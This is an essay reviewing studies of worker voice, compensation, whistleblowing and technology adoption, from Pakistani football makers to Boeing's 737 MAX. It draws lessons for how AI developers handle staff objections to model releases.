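Atkin and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the firms paid their workers. Most cutters earned a piece rate, so the new die lowered their pay by slowing them down, at least at first, while the owner kept the savings on material. The printers, who put designs on the material, had a similar problem because they had to adapt to the new layout. According to Atkin and colleagues, these workers resisted by misinforming owners about the value of the die. An owner who hadn't tried it would have found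 it hard to tell whether an objection was technical or financial.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. They offered one cutter and one printer at a random subset of these firms a lump sum of about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they could use the die competently. The payment was small for the firm but significantly increased adoption.

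A rough calculation shows why a single payment might be enough. Suppose the die slows a cutter by a fraction *d* for *T* months, and the cutter normally earns *w* a month. The loss is

*d* × *w* × *T*,

so a payment of one month's earnings covers it for up to 1/*d* months. At a slowdown of 10%, which is only an illustration, that would be ten months, probably long enough to learn the new method.

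The payment may also have worked by informing owners. Workers earned it only by using the die in front of the owner, who could then see that it worked. Some owners may have adopted the die for that reason, even if their workers remained unenthusiastic. Either way, the payment dealt with the conflict of interest, but the experiment can't separate the effect of compensating workers from that of informing owners. Only about 30 firms took part in the second stage, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

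The researchers had designed the die and knew that it saved material, so the cutters' objections were misleading and overcoming them helped the firms. The same payment could have persuaded a cutter to demonstrate a tool with a hidden defect. An owner can't tell from a worker's change of mind whether the tool is good or defective.

### A weekly meeting, a survey and a vote

Wu and Paluck tested employee voice at a Chinese clothing factory with 65 sewing groups and 1,752 workers, nearly all women. Every morning, supervisors set a target for each worker and lectured their groups on how to work. For six weeks, 31 randomly chosen groups replaced one of these meetings each week with a 20-minute discussion, in which a research assistant encouraged everyone to share ideas and personal goals while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, an assistant watched the usual meeting and took notes,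 so that any effect of being observed would be the same for both.

During those six weeks, workers in the discussion groups produced 10.6% more, measured by their earnings. The paper's figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%, so the effect is clearly positive but could be small. The effect lasted for nine weeks after the meetings ended. The discussion groups worked no more hours than the other groups, and 85% of their members stayed at the factory, against 77% in the other groups. Their members also reported more job satisfaction and a greater sense of control.

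Wu and Paluck found no evidence that the discussions spread useful information or led workers to set new goals. They think productivity rose because workers voiced their opinions more often. This explanation fits procedural fairness theory, though a break from being lectured might also have helped. A friendly outsider ran the discussions, so the result might differ if a supervisor ran them.

The workers' entire pay depended on how much they produced. Workers who worked harder because of the meetings also earned more, so the experiment shows what voice adds to a strong financial incentive, not whether it can replace one. The meetings also didn't involve a disputed decision, and nobody asked the workers to accept something they thought was wrong.

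In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice* (2022), Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham studied workers at Indian garment factories who had just received a smaller raise than they expected. The researchers randomly chose some of them for an anonymous survey about their working conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction. Those workers were less likely than the others to quit or miss work afterwards, and the effect was strongest among the most disappointed.

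The survey didn't change the raise, so people seem better able to tolerate a bad decision after a chance to complain about it. This is the opposite of the frustration effect that Folger described. One reason may be that the survey didn't promise to reconsider the raise, so workers had no new hopes to be disappointed. It was also anonymous, which made complaining safe. But lower turnover doesn't show that workers came to think the raise was fair.

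*Ceding Control* (Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Valencia in which some workers decided by vote how they would be paid. The 320 participants were divided into 80 small firms, each with a manager and three workers, who spent 14 minutes adding up two-digit numbers. Workers were paid either 50 cents for each correct answer or through a tournament in which the best performer got 60% of the money, the second 30% and the third 10%. All the workers voted on which scheme they wanted, and the manager decided, without seeing the votes, whether to follow the result or make the choice alone.

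Output was seven to twelve percentage points higher in firms where the workers' vote counted. Only 20 of the 80 managers gave up control, even though their own pay depended on the workers' output. Most managers who kept control chose the tournament, while most workers voted for the piece rate.

The workers in the comparison group had also voted, then learned the result and that the manager had chosen without it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect frustration among workers whose vote didn't count, rather than motivation among those whose vote did. An earlier experiment by Mellizo and colleagues had no managers and imposed some pay schemes at random. It found a slightly smaller effect, of at most seven to nine points, which suggests that a real vote has some effect of its own. The larger effect in the later experiment might also reflect the trust that a manager shows by giving up control.

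### Compensating a loss and hearing an objection

These experiments can't be ranked by effect size because they measure different things.

| Setting | What workers received | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia pyjama factory | A part in designing the job and setting the rate | Output and quits | Better on both, but pay and training also differed |
| Norwegian footwear factory | More say over how they organised work | Output and attitudes | No difference in output, some better attitudes |
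| Pakistani football makers | A payment of about a month's earnings | Firms' adoption of a tool | Higher |
| Chinese clothing factory | Six weekly discussions | Output, retention and attitudes | Better on all three |
| Indian garment factories | One anonymous survey | Quits and absences | Fewer of both |
| Spanish laboratory | A binding vote on pay | Output | Higher |

Pay worked in Sialkot because the cutters objected that the new method would reduce their earnings, and the payment made up the difference. Listening to them would have done little good by itself, because they could already talk to the owners, and what they said was misleading. But if a cutter had objected that the die could injure whoever used it next, a month's pay would not have removed the danger, though it could have silenced him.

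At an AI developer, the closest parallel to the new die is a delayed release, because a delay can reduce the value of employees' equity. Compensating employees for that loss would remove this reason to oppose a delay, but paying them to accept a release would not address the objection that the model might harm other people. The Sialkot experiment also suggests that a company should find out what staff stand to gain or lose before it accepts their technical opinions. Employees who would profit from a release have a reason to play down its risks, just as the cutters had a reason to play down the value of the die.

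It is harder to tell when voice works, because no experiment here varied how often people could speak or how much their words counted while keeping everything else the same. One plausible but untested explanation is that voice works when it is repeated and has consequences. The Chinese workers spoke every week and the Spanish vote was binding, while the bare promise of input in Armstrong and colleagues' survey experiment was neither repeated nor binding and had no effect. But the Indian survey reduced quits even though it happened once and did not affect the raise, and the Chinese discussions gave workers no formal power. A simpler explanation is that people in China, India and Spain actually got to speak or vote, whereas respondents in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment only read that they could. None of these experiments included workers who objected on behalf of other people, and such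 workers would probably care more about whether speaking up had consequences.

*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes an experiment that would move this research from factories to professional work. Tamme and Levin, of the Technical University of Munich, would randomly assign about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm to no organised way of speaking up, surveys supported by a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. They would follow the consultants' performance for three to six months. The paper has no results yet.

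Tamme and Levin want to separate two ways in which voice might improve performance. Managers may act on useful suggestions, or people may feel better because someone listened. They expect an AI agent to be good at collecting suggestions but possibly worse at making people feel heard. They plan to count the suggestions the firm carries out and survey the consultants' well-being. However, the trial would randomise only who or what listens, not whether the firm acts on what it hears. If consultants whose suggestions the firm carries out also perform better, this may be because better consultants make better suggestions. To test whether the firm's response matters, a firm would have to promise some randomly chosen teams that it would act on their objections or explain in writing why not, and then ask the teams whether they agreed with its decisions.

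## Studies of firms, unions and works councils

In the factory experiments, workers had only as much say as a manager or researcher chose to give them, usually for a short time. A union contract or a statute can give workers a say that management can't simply withdraw, and researchers can follow the results for years. But researchers can rarely choose which firms have these arrangements. A well-run firm may consult its staff, pay them well and also pick better technology, in which case its workers will like the technology more even if the consultation had no effect.

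Raw correlations between unionisation and research spending can mislead. American studies had found that unions reduced spending on research and development, and *R&D and Unionism* (Menezes-Filho, Ulph and van Reenen, 1998) found the same negative correlation in British data. It disappeared once the analysis allowed for factors such as how much innovative technology was available in each industry.

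The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Managers have the most reason to consult workers when they expect trouble over a change, so consultation may be more common with unpopular technologies and therefore look useless or even harmful.

### British workplaces in the 1980s

Daniel (1987), in *Workplace industrial relations and technical change*, drew on a large official survey of British workplaces from 1984 and found that workers backed new technology more readily than reorganisations of their work. One likely reason is that a new machine is a sign that the owner means to keep the plant open, whereas a reorganisation often means more work for the same pay.

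The 1984 survey questioned managers and worker representatives but not the workers themselves, so managers may have reported the support they hoped to see. For *Worker Support for Organisational and Technical Change* (1993), Hogarth went back to fourteen of the manufacturing plants in 1989 and 1990 and interviewed production workers too. The results were consistent with Daniel's.

Other evidence from the period is consistent with this. Clark's *Line Managers, Human Resource Specialists and Technical Change* describes widespread and persistent support for technical change among manual and non-manual workers. *Technology accepted by British, says survey*, a 1985 article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported on a separate British study of 776 workplaces. Opposition was a main obstacle to new technology in only 7% of them, and about 70% of office staff welcomed word processors.

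Workers had so little resistance to new technology to begin with that consultation can't be why most of them accepted it. Consultation may still have mattered in the few workplaces where people objected, but we can learn little about those from averages across ordinary workplaces. An AI developer whose safety staff consider a release dangerous is much more like the workplaces where people objected.

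### Clinics that involved their staff

Litwin (2011), in *Technological Change at Work*, made a cleaner comparison because similar clinics received the same software at the same time. In summer 2005 the American health provider Kaiser Permanente gave its clinics around Portland, Oregon, a new appointment booking system. Under the old system, clerks often couldn't see when a doctor was free and had to pass the caller to a medical assistant.

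Two union members sat on the regional project team, and 15 to 20 front-line staff, known as super-users, learned the system first, trained their colleagues and carried suggestions back to managers. Front-line staff pointed out that the clinics couldn't switch one at a time, because patients used several of them. Managers took the advice, so everyone had to be trained before the launch, partly in the evenings and at weekends. The super-users then had to defend this unpopular schedule to their colleagues.

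Some clinics involved their staff much more than others. Litwin surveyed 396 employees about their involvement and compared their answers with some 43,000 patient questionnaires covering 16 clinics over nearly three years. In simplified form, the model is

*S* = *βM* + *γI* + *δ*(*M* × *I*) + time trends,

where *S* is patients' satisfaction with the time it took to book, *M* is 1 once the system was running and 0 before, and *I* is staff involvement. The coefficient *δ* measures whether clinics with more involvement got more out of the system. They did. The improvement was more than 50% larger in clinics that scored one standard deviation above average on involvement.

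This result calls for caution for several reasons. The estimate of *γ* was slightly negative, so the more involved clinics may have started behind the others and had more room to improve. Litwin surveyed the staff two years after the launch, when people in clinics where it had gone well may have remembered more involvement. Four of the eight questions concerned help or training from a co-worker, which isn't really voice. Litwin found a similar pattern for the individual questions, which partly eases this concern, but good training could still explain much of the result.

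The study measured patients' satisfaction, not whether staff liked the system or agreed with the decision to buy it. All of the clinics' unionised staff had financial protection, because Kaiser had already signed a national agreement with its unions covering jobs and wages during the project. The study therefore shows what involvement may add once staff no longer fear for their pay, but not whether involvement would have worked without that protection.

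### Finland's 150-employee threshold

The closest thing to a causal test of a legal right to voice comes from Finland. In 1991 a new law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms on either side of the threshold before and after the law. They sorted the firms by their size in 1988, so that a firm couldn't change groups by hiring or shrinking once the law was coming. The estimated effect of the law is

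(larger firms after − larger firms before) − (smaller firms after − smaller firms before).

Subtracting the change in the smaller firms removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. This matters because Finland fell into a deep recession at the same time, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. The estimate would still be wrong if the recession affected larger firms differently. However, the two groups had similar trends before the law, and the results were similar in several checks, such as looking only at firms closer to the threshold.

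| Outcome | Estimated effect of the right |
|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Up about 7% (95% interval roughly 1% to 14%) |
| Moves to another employer | Down 0.7 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Involuntary departures into joblessness | Down about 2 percentage points, or 14% |
| Average wages | Up about 2%, marginally significant |
| Workers' ratings of their jobs | Up 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, borderline significant |
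| Sickness absence and profit margins | No effect |

The law gave workers very little power. Firms and workers could negotiate the form of representation. If they could not agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on the board or the management team, and the firm chose which. Early on, most firms that took part put representatives on the management team, where fewer than 2% of those representatives could vote. The law produced consultation far more often than codetermination. About half of the firms just above the threshold adopted representation because of the law, so the effect in those firms was probably larger than the averages in the table.

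Hirschman's theory predicts that employees with a voice will quit less, but Harju and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. However, other work was so scarce in Finland in the early 1990s that few people would have quit anyway. Rival companies compete to hire AI developers' staff, so the Finnish result is weak evidence about whether a stronger voice would keep them from leaving.

Involuntary departures also fell, even though the representatives had no formal role in layoffs. One explanation is that managers find it hard to convince workers that business is bad, since workers suspect an excuse to cut pay. A representative who has seen the accounts can confirm that it is, and the two sides can then look for something less drastic than layoffs. If this is right, consultation can change a decision even when workers have no veto, at least when management would also prefer an alternative.

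The effects on satisfaction and quitting in Finland were weaker than in field experiments in the Indian garment industry and Chinese manufacturing. Finnish workers already had a good deal of voice. Collective agreements covered about 95% of them in 1990, and nearly every firm of this size had a shop-floor representative. A new channel for voice presumably adds less where workers already have others, and most AI developers' staff have no such representatives.

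Stronger forms of codetermination are harder to assess. German employees elect works councils, which represent them within a company and can veto some decisions, and they also elect members of company boards. Harju and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether such rights raise wages and some evidence that they raise productivity and reduce dismissals. But German workers gained the right to be heard and the right to decide together, so researchers can't tell which of the two is responsible for any effects.

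### Works councils and new technology

Across Europe, workers mostly don't seem to use their legal rights to keep technology out. Belloc, Burdin and Landini studied more than 20,000 European establishments in 2022 and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools. *If you want to reap the benefits of Artificial intelligence, talk to your employees*, an article from IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, summarises their explanation. Establishments with representatives tend to do more training, share more information and plan working hours better, all of which makes new technology more useful.

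Monitoring is a harder case because workers have an obvious reason to resist it. In *Contested Transparency*, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) studied whether establishments in 28 countries used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. In their model, employee representation makes monitoring less valuable to the employer by limiting how the data can be used to punish people. But it also reassures workers that someone will prevent abuse, so they are less likely to lose trust and motivation. The employer adopts monitoring if it raises profits after both effects.

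The second effect seems stronger. Establishments with representation used monitoring more, even when Burdin and colleagues compared establishments close to the size thresholds in national rules on representation. In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, employers need the works council's approval to introduce monitoring technology. Management may find a tool easier to introduce when workers had the power to refuse it but negotiated limits instead.

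Burdin and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with Lewis's survey experiment, in which having a voice barely changed workers' view of surveillance. One possible explanation is that a works council can often restrict how the employer uses the data. Workers may also dislike monitoring just as much under a works council but put up with it. Burdin and colleagues measured whether establishments used monitoring, not what workers thought of it.

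Some firms may instead buy robots to escape their workers' bargaining power, in which case adoption doesn't show that the workers agreed. Burdin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Giorgio Presidente, which found that labour-friendly institutions encourage automation, particularly where employers have sunk a lot of money into equipment and are vulnerable to workers' demands. The pattern also isn't universal. In Germany, Genz and colleagues found in 2019 that works councils reduced the use of digital technologies, except in plants where many workers did physically demanding jobs.

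### Surveys of influence and satisfaction

Surveys of individual workers find much larger differences but are the easiest to misread. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that, among more than 18,000 American workers, 58% of those with a lot of influence over which technologies their workplace adopts were highly satisfied with their job, compared with 24% of those with none. People with that much influence are often senior and well paid, which would make many of them satisfied anyway.

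Gallup's figures are better evidence of what workers want. Only 37% had at least some influence over new technology, while 71% thought they and their co-workers should. Overall, 55% had less say in technology than they thought they should have, and the share was higher for pay, at 69%.

In a 2020 British survey by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), a professional body for personnel managers, 70% of employees whose employer had consulted them about new technology viewed its effect on job quality positively, compared with 20% of the rest. This is a correlation, though it is often used to argue for consultation and IPA calls it perhaps the "killer statistic". Employers may be more willing to consult about technology that improves jobs, and people who like a new system may be more likely to remember being consulted.

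Even so, the gap is hard to explain entirely by employers' choice of technology. If consultation had no effect, and everyone liked good technologies and nobody liked bad ones, good technologies would have to make up 70% of those that employers consulted about and only 20% of the others. If reactions were less uniform, the difference would have to be bigger. Some of the gap may therefore be a real effect of consultation, but the survey can't show how much. Only about a third of employees had been consulted, either directly or through their representatives.

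### Using voice to get paid

Survey experiments can separate voice from financial reward by offering one group a say in decisions and another a bonus, but in real workplaces people often use their say to ask for money. In the 1980s, British unions negotiated agreements on new technology that official union policy presented as a step towards industrial democracy. Markey found in *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain* that most unions treated these agreements as productivity deals.

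The same demand can emerge where managers introduced participation for their own reasons. Sirianni, in *Worker Participation in the Late Twentieth Century*, describes a General Foods dog-food plant in Topeka that began an experiment in participation in 1970, partly to keep out a union. Teams divided the work among themselves, and members got a raise for each new task they learned. Productivity was high and absenteeism low. But after a few years the workers had learned most of the tasks, so their raises slowed while the plant kept doing well. They came to feel they deserved a larger share of its success.

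Schulz, Valizade and Stuart (2025), in *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom*, looked for a similar link with AI. They combined a 2023 survey of about 5,500 British employees with interviews at 2,001 employers. Pay was higher among lower-skilled workers who used AI heavily, and lower-qualified workers gained more where employees had a say in setting pay. A link between having a say over pay and being paid better isn't very surprising. The data also matched employees only to the average for employers of similar size in the same industry and region, not to their own employers. Schulz and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone accepted the technology.

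Kaiser and its unions had agreed in advance on job and wage protections, which probably made it easier for the super-users to focus on whether the booking system worked. An AI developer that gave staff a formal say over releases could likewise agree in advance on compensation for delays.

### What the rights cover

Most of these rights concern how an employer introduces a technology and how it affects staff. Kaiser's agreement protected jobs and wages, and a works council's power over monitoring protects employees' privacy. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 Finnish worker representatives in 2020, the representatives' most common goals were good working conditions and avoiding layoffs. None of the studies tested whether employee voice made a product safer for people outside the firm.

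Managers also tend to set the limits of participation in advance. Howard and Schneider describe an ambitious method called ETHICS, which Enid Mumford developed with the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Once managers have decided to automate a department, workers from all its occupations form a design group. One guide to the method recommends including a few devil's advocates. The group studies the workplace, proposes new ways to organise it and helps choose the technology. But a management steering committee sets the boundaries of the group's work, and the group has little influence over management's larger decisions about the technology.

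Outsiders can still benefit from this kind of voice when they want the same thing as the staff and the firm. Kaiser's patients spent less time on the phone partly because clerks knew what went wrong with bookings and everyone wanted to fix it. Safety staff at an AI developer can similarly help outsiders by finding a flaw that the company can fix before the launch date. If the only remedy is to postpone a profitable release, these interests diverge, and a right to comment on the rollout is of little use.

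A seat on the board has the widest scope, since a board can discuss any major decision, including whether a product is safe to sell. Finnish law excludes employee representatives from some subjects, such as choosing and paying managers, but not from decisions about product safety. But in the 2020 survey, fewer than 5% of representatives felt they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said that "everything comes already decided".

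An employee director at an AI developer would probably see the safety evidence before a release and could raise objections directly with the people deciding. With a fifth of the votes, employee directors would need other directors' support to block the release. They would answer to the colleagues who elected them, many of whom might own shares, and not to the public.

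## Pay and consent when other people bear the risk

Pay won over the football cutters in Sialkot because it compensated them for what they stood to lose. It can't do that for a researcher who thinks a model could help terrorists build a weapon, because other people would bear the loss. Research on nuclear waste sites, immoral work, accounting fraud and aircraft safety covers objections based on danger or morality, so it is probably a better guide to this researcher's response than research on automation.

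Pay can reduce staff objections to a deployment decision in three ways. It can persuade staff that the decision is right. It can change who works at the company, if people who don't mind such decisions join and people who do mind leave or never apply. Or it can lead staff who still object to stop saying so. Managers hear fewer objections in all three cases, but objectors come to agree only in the first. Even then, they have no better reason than before to think the model is safe, because pay is not evidence of safety.

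### A village and a nuclear waste site

In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository, whether they would accept the repository. They then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident each year. The results, published in 1997, became the best-known evidence for crowding-out, the idea that payment can weaken a moral motive. *Crowding-out* (Solving for Pattern, 2013) reports that acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206.

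The first of these drops means that at least half of the residents who had said yes changed their answer after hearing about the money. The size of the offer, which went up to about $8,700 per person, made no difference. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee offered more to the people who had refused, only one accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought that many residents had first agreed out of civic duty, since the waste has to go somewhere, and that payment turned the duty into a transaction. Residents may also have seen the offer as a bribe and refused it to show that they weren't for sale. Or they may have taken an offer of thousands of dollars per person as a sign that the site was dangerous. Few residents saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk when the researchers asked, but people don't always know what influenced them, so the offer could still have made the site seem more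 dangerous.

Schnedler and Vanberg (2014), in *Playing 'Hard to Get'*, suggest that people who think they can earn a reward for doing something have a reason to hold back in the hope of a bigger one. This explanation involves neither morals nor danger. The higher offers failed, which counts against it, though some residents may have been waiting for even more.

Asking the same people twice is also a weakness of the design, because they may change their answer because the question has changed. A later German experiment on new power lines avoided this problem by asking each person only once and varying the compensation at random. Payments to the community made no difference to acceptance, and payments to individuals lowered it.

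The Swiss result applies only partly to AI staff. The villagers would have borne the risk themselves, and their sense of duty was a reason to accept it. They therefore have more in common with staff who support a risky release because they believe in the company's mission than with staff who object to one out of conscience.

The rival explanations would also apply to different staff. Researchers who tested a model would learn little about its dangers from a bonus, but a colleague in sales might reasonably wonder whether the offer was a sign of danger. Staff whom the company can't easily replace seem most likely to bargain.

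### Compensation or a fair procedure

Later research on siting compares what people receive with how the authorities decide. Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rank descriptions of how a nuclear waste site might be chosen. In all three studies, descriptions with a fair process ranked highest and those with a bad outcome ranked lowest. How benefits and burdens were shared mattered little.

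Krütli (2015) concludes that a fair procedure is necessary for acceptance but doesn't guarantee it. Clear rules, transparency and meaningful information ranked ahead of a voice or decision power. Krütli still sees a practical use for voice, because outsiders who challenge technical experts may get them to raise safety standards.

If AI staff think the same way, inviting comments might win a developer less acceptance than announcing in advance which test results would stop a release and then showing staff the results. However, most residents have to judge the procedure because they can't check a geologist's work, whereas staff who ran the tests can judge the decision itself. A fair procedure may therefore do less to help those staff accept a decision they think is wrong.

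Compensation seems to work better for wind farms, which most people find much less frightening than nuclear waste. *Can't buy me acceptance?* reports a survey experiment with 811 Germans in which cheaper electricity and payments to the municipality or for social purposes made people more willing to accept a wind farm near their homes. These offers appealed to supporters and to the large group without strong views, but did not win over the small group of opponents.

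A developer could easily take false reassurance from a similar result among its own staff. If most employees have mild doubts about a release, a generous payment might raise average support without changing the minds of the few who know of a serious problem, whose objections matter most.

The form of the payment seems to matter too. In *Zustimmung zum Ausbau der Windenergie und zur finanziellen Beteiligung*, a survey of about 7,000 Germans, Sommer, Weickardt and colleagues found that support for wind power was higher when people favoured or expected some kinds of benefit and lower when they favoured or expected others.

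Cheaper electricity, fixed yearly payments to the municipality and the chance to buy shares were associated with more support, while fixed yearly payments to local residents were associated with less. These are only correlations, but they fit the earlier suggestion that equity looks less like a bribe than a launch bonus does.

Even with nuclear waste, most people don't object to compensation itself. In gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% of Swiss respondents agreed that the host region should get a reward, as long as it wasn't excessive. This may be partly because most of them wouldn't live near the site, but they may also have distinguished between paying people for a burden and paying for their consent.

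### Who takes the job

Pay can also change who works at a company. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, start from a simple model in which a worker takes a job if

*w* − *c* − *θm* ≥ *u*.

A worker will accept the job only if the wage *w* is at least *u* + *c* + *θm*, where *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative, *c* is the cost of the effort, *m* is how immoral the job seems, and *θ* is how much the worker minds that. People who mind least will work for the lowest wages, so they tend to get the jobs. If there aren't enough of them, employers have to pay more.

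Suppose two researchers would each do an ordinary job for $300,000. One has no objection to an AI developer's releases, while the other objects and would need an extra $100,000 to work there. At a salary of $350,000, only the first takes the job. At $450,000, both do, but the second still thinks the releases are wrong. Higher pay can therefore bring in people who accept the job without agreeing with the releases, as well as people who don't mind them.

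Schneider and colleagues first looked for the wage premium in Swiss labour data from 2010 to 2016. They asked students and a broadly representative sample of the public to rate how immoral various industries were. Weapons manufacturing and tobacco wholesaling were among those rated poorly. An industry rated one standard deviation worse paid about 7–15% more per hour, after adjusting for factors such as workers' age and experience. These industries might pay more for other reasons, so the researchers also created small labour markets in a laboratory.

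In the first experiment, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying, at a possible cost to another player and a charity. They then competed for work as advisers. In the immoral version of the job, they had to steer a client towards the one option out of ten that paid the client nothing and reduced a donation for malaria treatment. Participants who had lied for money in the game sought this work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. Almost everyone sought the harmless version. The harmless job paid around 3 francs per round, and the immoral one paid about 2.6 francs more.

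The second experiment tested a common reason for taking a job one disapproves of, that somebody worse would otherwise do it. Schneider and colleagues divided 354 participants between markets for harmful, beneficial and neutral versions of a job. The 144 in the harmful version could take work that involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulation. If they refused, somebody else or a computer did the job anyway. If they took it, they could give up 0.2 francs to reduce the amount moved. Someone who cared only about the harm should have taken the job and reduced that amount. But participants who hadn't lied for gain were still about 21 percentage points less likely to end up in the job than those who had.

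A safety researcher may give the same reason for staying at a developer that seems reckless. The experiment suggests that many conscientious people won't find that reason convincing enough, and that a company can lose them even when they could do some good by staying.

But the people who took the harmful job paid to reduce the harm about 17 percentage points more often than those who took the beneficial version paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues hadn't expected this. Higher wages seem to explain part of it, and some participants may have wanted to make up for taking the job. A workforce that is less bothered by a company's decisions may therefore still take some steps to make them safer.

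The participants were mostly students playing for small sums and, unlike AI staff, they broadly agreed on which job was immoral. Some AI staff join a developer because they think their work will make AI safer, so a developer may attract people who support its releases on moral grounds. In either case, support among staff can rise without anyone changing their mind.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

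A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worthless if the share price stays below that level. An employee with options stands to lose money if the public learns of a fraud at the company and the share price falls. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied whether companies that misreported their finances gave ordinary employees more options, and whether those employees were less likely to report it.

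Fortune (2017) describes a sample of 663 firms that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. These firms granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than firms that nobody had accused, and their grants fell by 32% once it stopped. Firms that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than those that a whistleblower exposed. The 78% figure is a difference in the size of grants, not a reduction in whistleblowing, and it doesn't directly measure how many employees would have spoken up without the options.

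Call and colleagues compared each firm's option grants with its own grants in other years and with those of other firms, so lasting differences between companies can't explain the whole pattern, but differences in timing could. A company may grant more options when it is growing fast or short of cash, and managers may be more tempted to misreport at those times. Whistleblowers may also be more common at firms that were already treating staff badly and paying them less. The sample leaves out misreporting that never came to light, including any that employees' silence kept hidden.

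In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. That seems fair, because the study makes it plausible that equity discourages whistleblowing but doesn't establish that it does, or that managers gave out options for that purpose.

Later work is also divided on theory. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that shareholders gain in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows, which should make employees with equity more willing to report it. For the opposite view, it cites Call and colleagues and a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, which found that stock employees can sell freely discourages reporting. Both arguments could be right about different kinds of report. An employee with equity has good reason to raise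 a problem early and privately, while the company can still fix it cheaply, and good reason not to tell a regulator or a journalist.

### The cost of speaking up

Equity is only one of the things an employee may lose. In a simplified version, an employee reports a problem if

*m* + *R* > *pL* + *D*,

where *m* is the value the employee places on reporting it, *R* is any reward for doing so, *p* is the chance of being fired, *L* is what losing the job would cost, and *D* is how much the employee's own equity would fall if the report became public. Options increase *D*. Other researchers have studied what happens when *L* or *R* changes.

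Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied the effects of large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were justified. A summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if whistleblowers never lost their jobs. That figure is an extrapolation from changes in benefits to a protection that no law fully provides.

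This is better evidence of silencing than the study of options, because individual employers don't control unemployment benefits. It shows that a substantial number of people knew about real hazards and kept quiet because of what might happen to them if they spoke up. However, many of them would presumably have protected themselves as well as their colleagues by speaking up, whereas AI staff would often be speaking up for strangers.

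Fear of losing a job also affects which complaints people make. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) found that harassment complaints became more than 30% more selective after North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits by half, which suggests that people with weaker or less certain cases stayed silent. At an AI developer, early warnings about a new model will often be uncertain because nobody has seen the failure before, so they are probably the first warnings that fear would suppress.

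Financial rewards can also encourage people to speak up, depending on who pays and for what. Under the American False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that when court decisions increased these rewards, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger proportion of them.

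For highly paid AI staff, unemployment benefits are too small to matter much, but equity can make both *L* and *D* very large. Under OpenAI's former exit agreements, employees could lose equity for criticising the company even after they left. A law against retaliation can reduce *p* but not *D*, because an employee with complete job security would still lose money if a truthful warning lowered the company's value.

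### Boeing's authorised representatives

Staff can also speak up and find that nothing happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. Boeing pays its authorised representatives, but they act on the FAA's behalf. In November 2016, while seeking certification for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed more than 520 of them.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of survey respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned workload, schedules and confusion over having two roles. When Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% understood how to report such pressure, but people can know how to report a problem without expecting a report to change anything.

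The survey measured what people felt, so it doesn't show how often they gave in. The committee describes one decision in detail. In August 2017, Boeing learned that an alert for conflicting sensor readings didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft. An authorised representative agreed that the repair could wait, and Boeing put it off until 2020. One employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing", but Boeing never sent one. By October 2018, when a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, the company had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Faulty sensor data contributed to that crash and to a second one in Ethiopia. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert wasn't critical to safety, so the representative may have agreed sincerely.

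Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, had no such formal role. In the summer of 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was endangering safety and recommended temporarily halting production, but Boeing didn't slow down. He wrote to the board in February 2019 and got no reply. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either accident. His case mainly shows how far up a company a warning can go without affecting its schedule.

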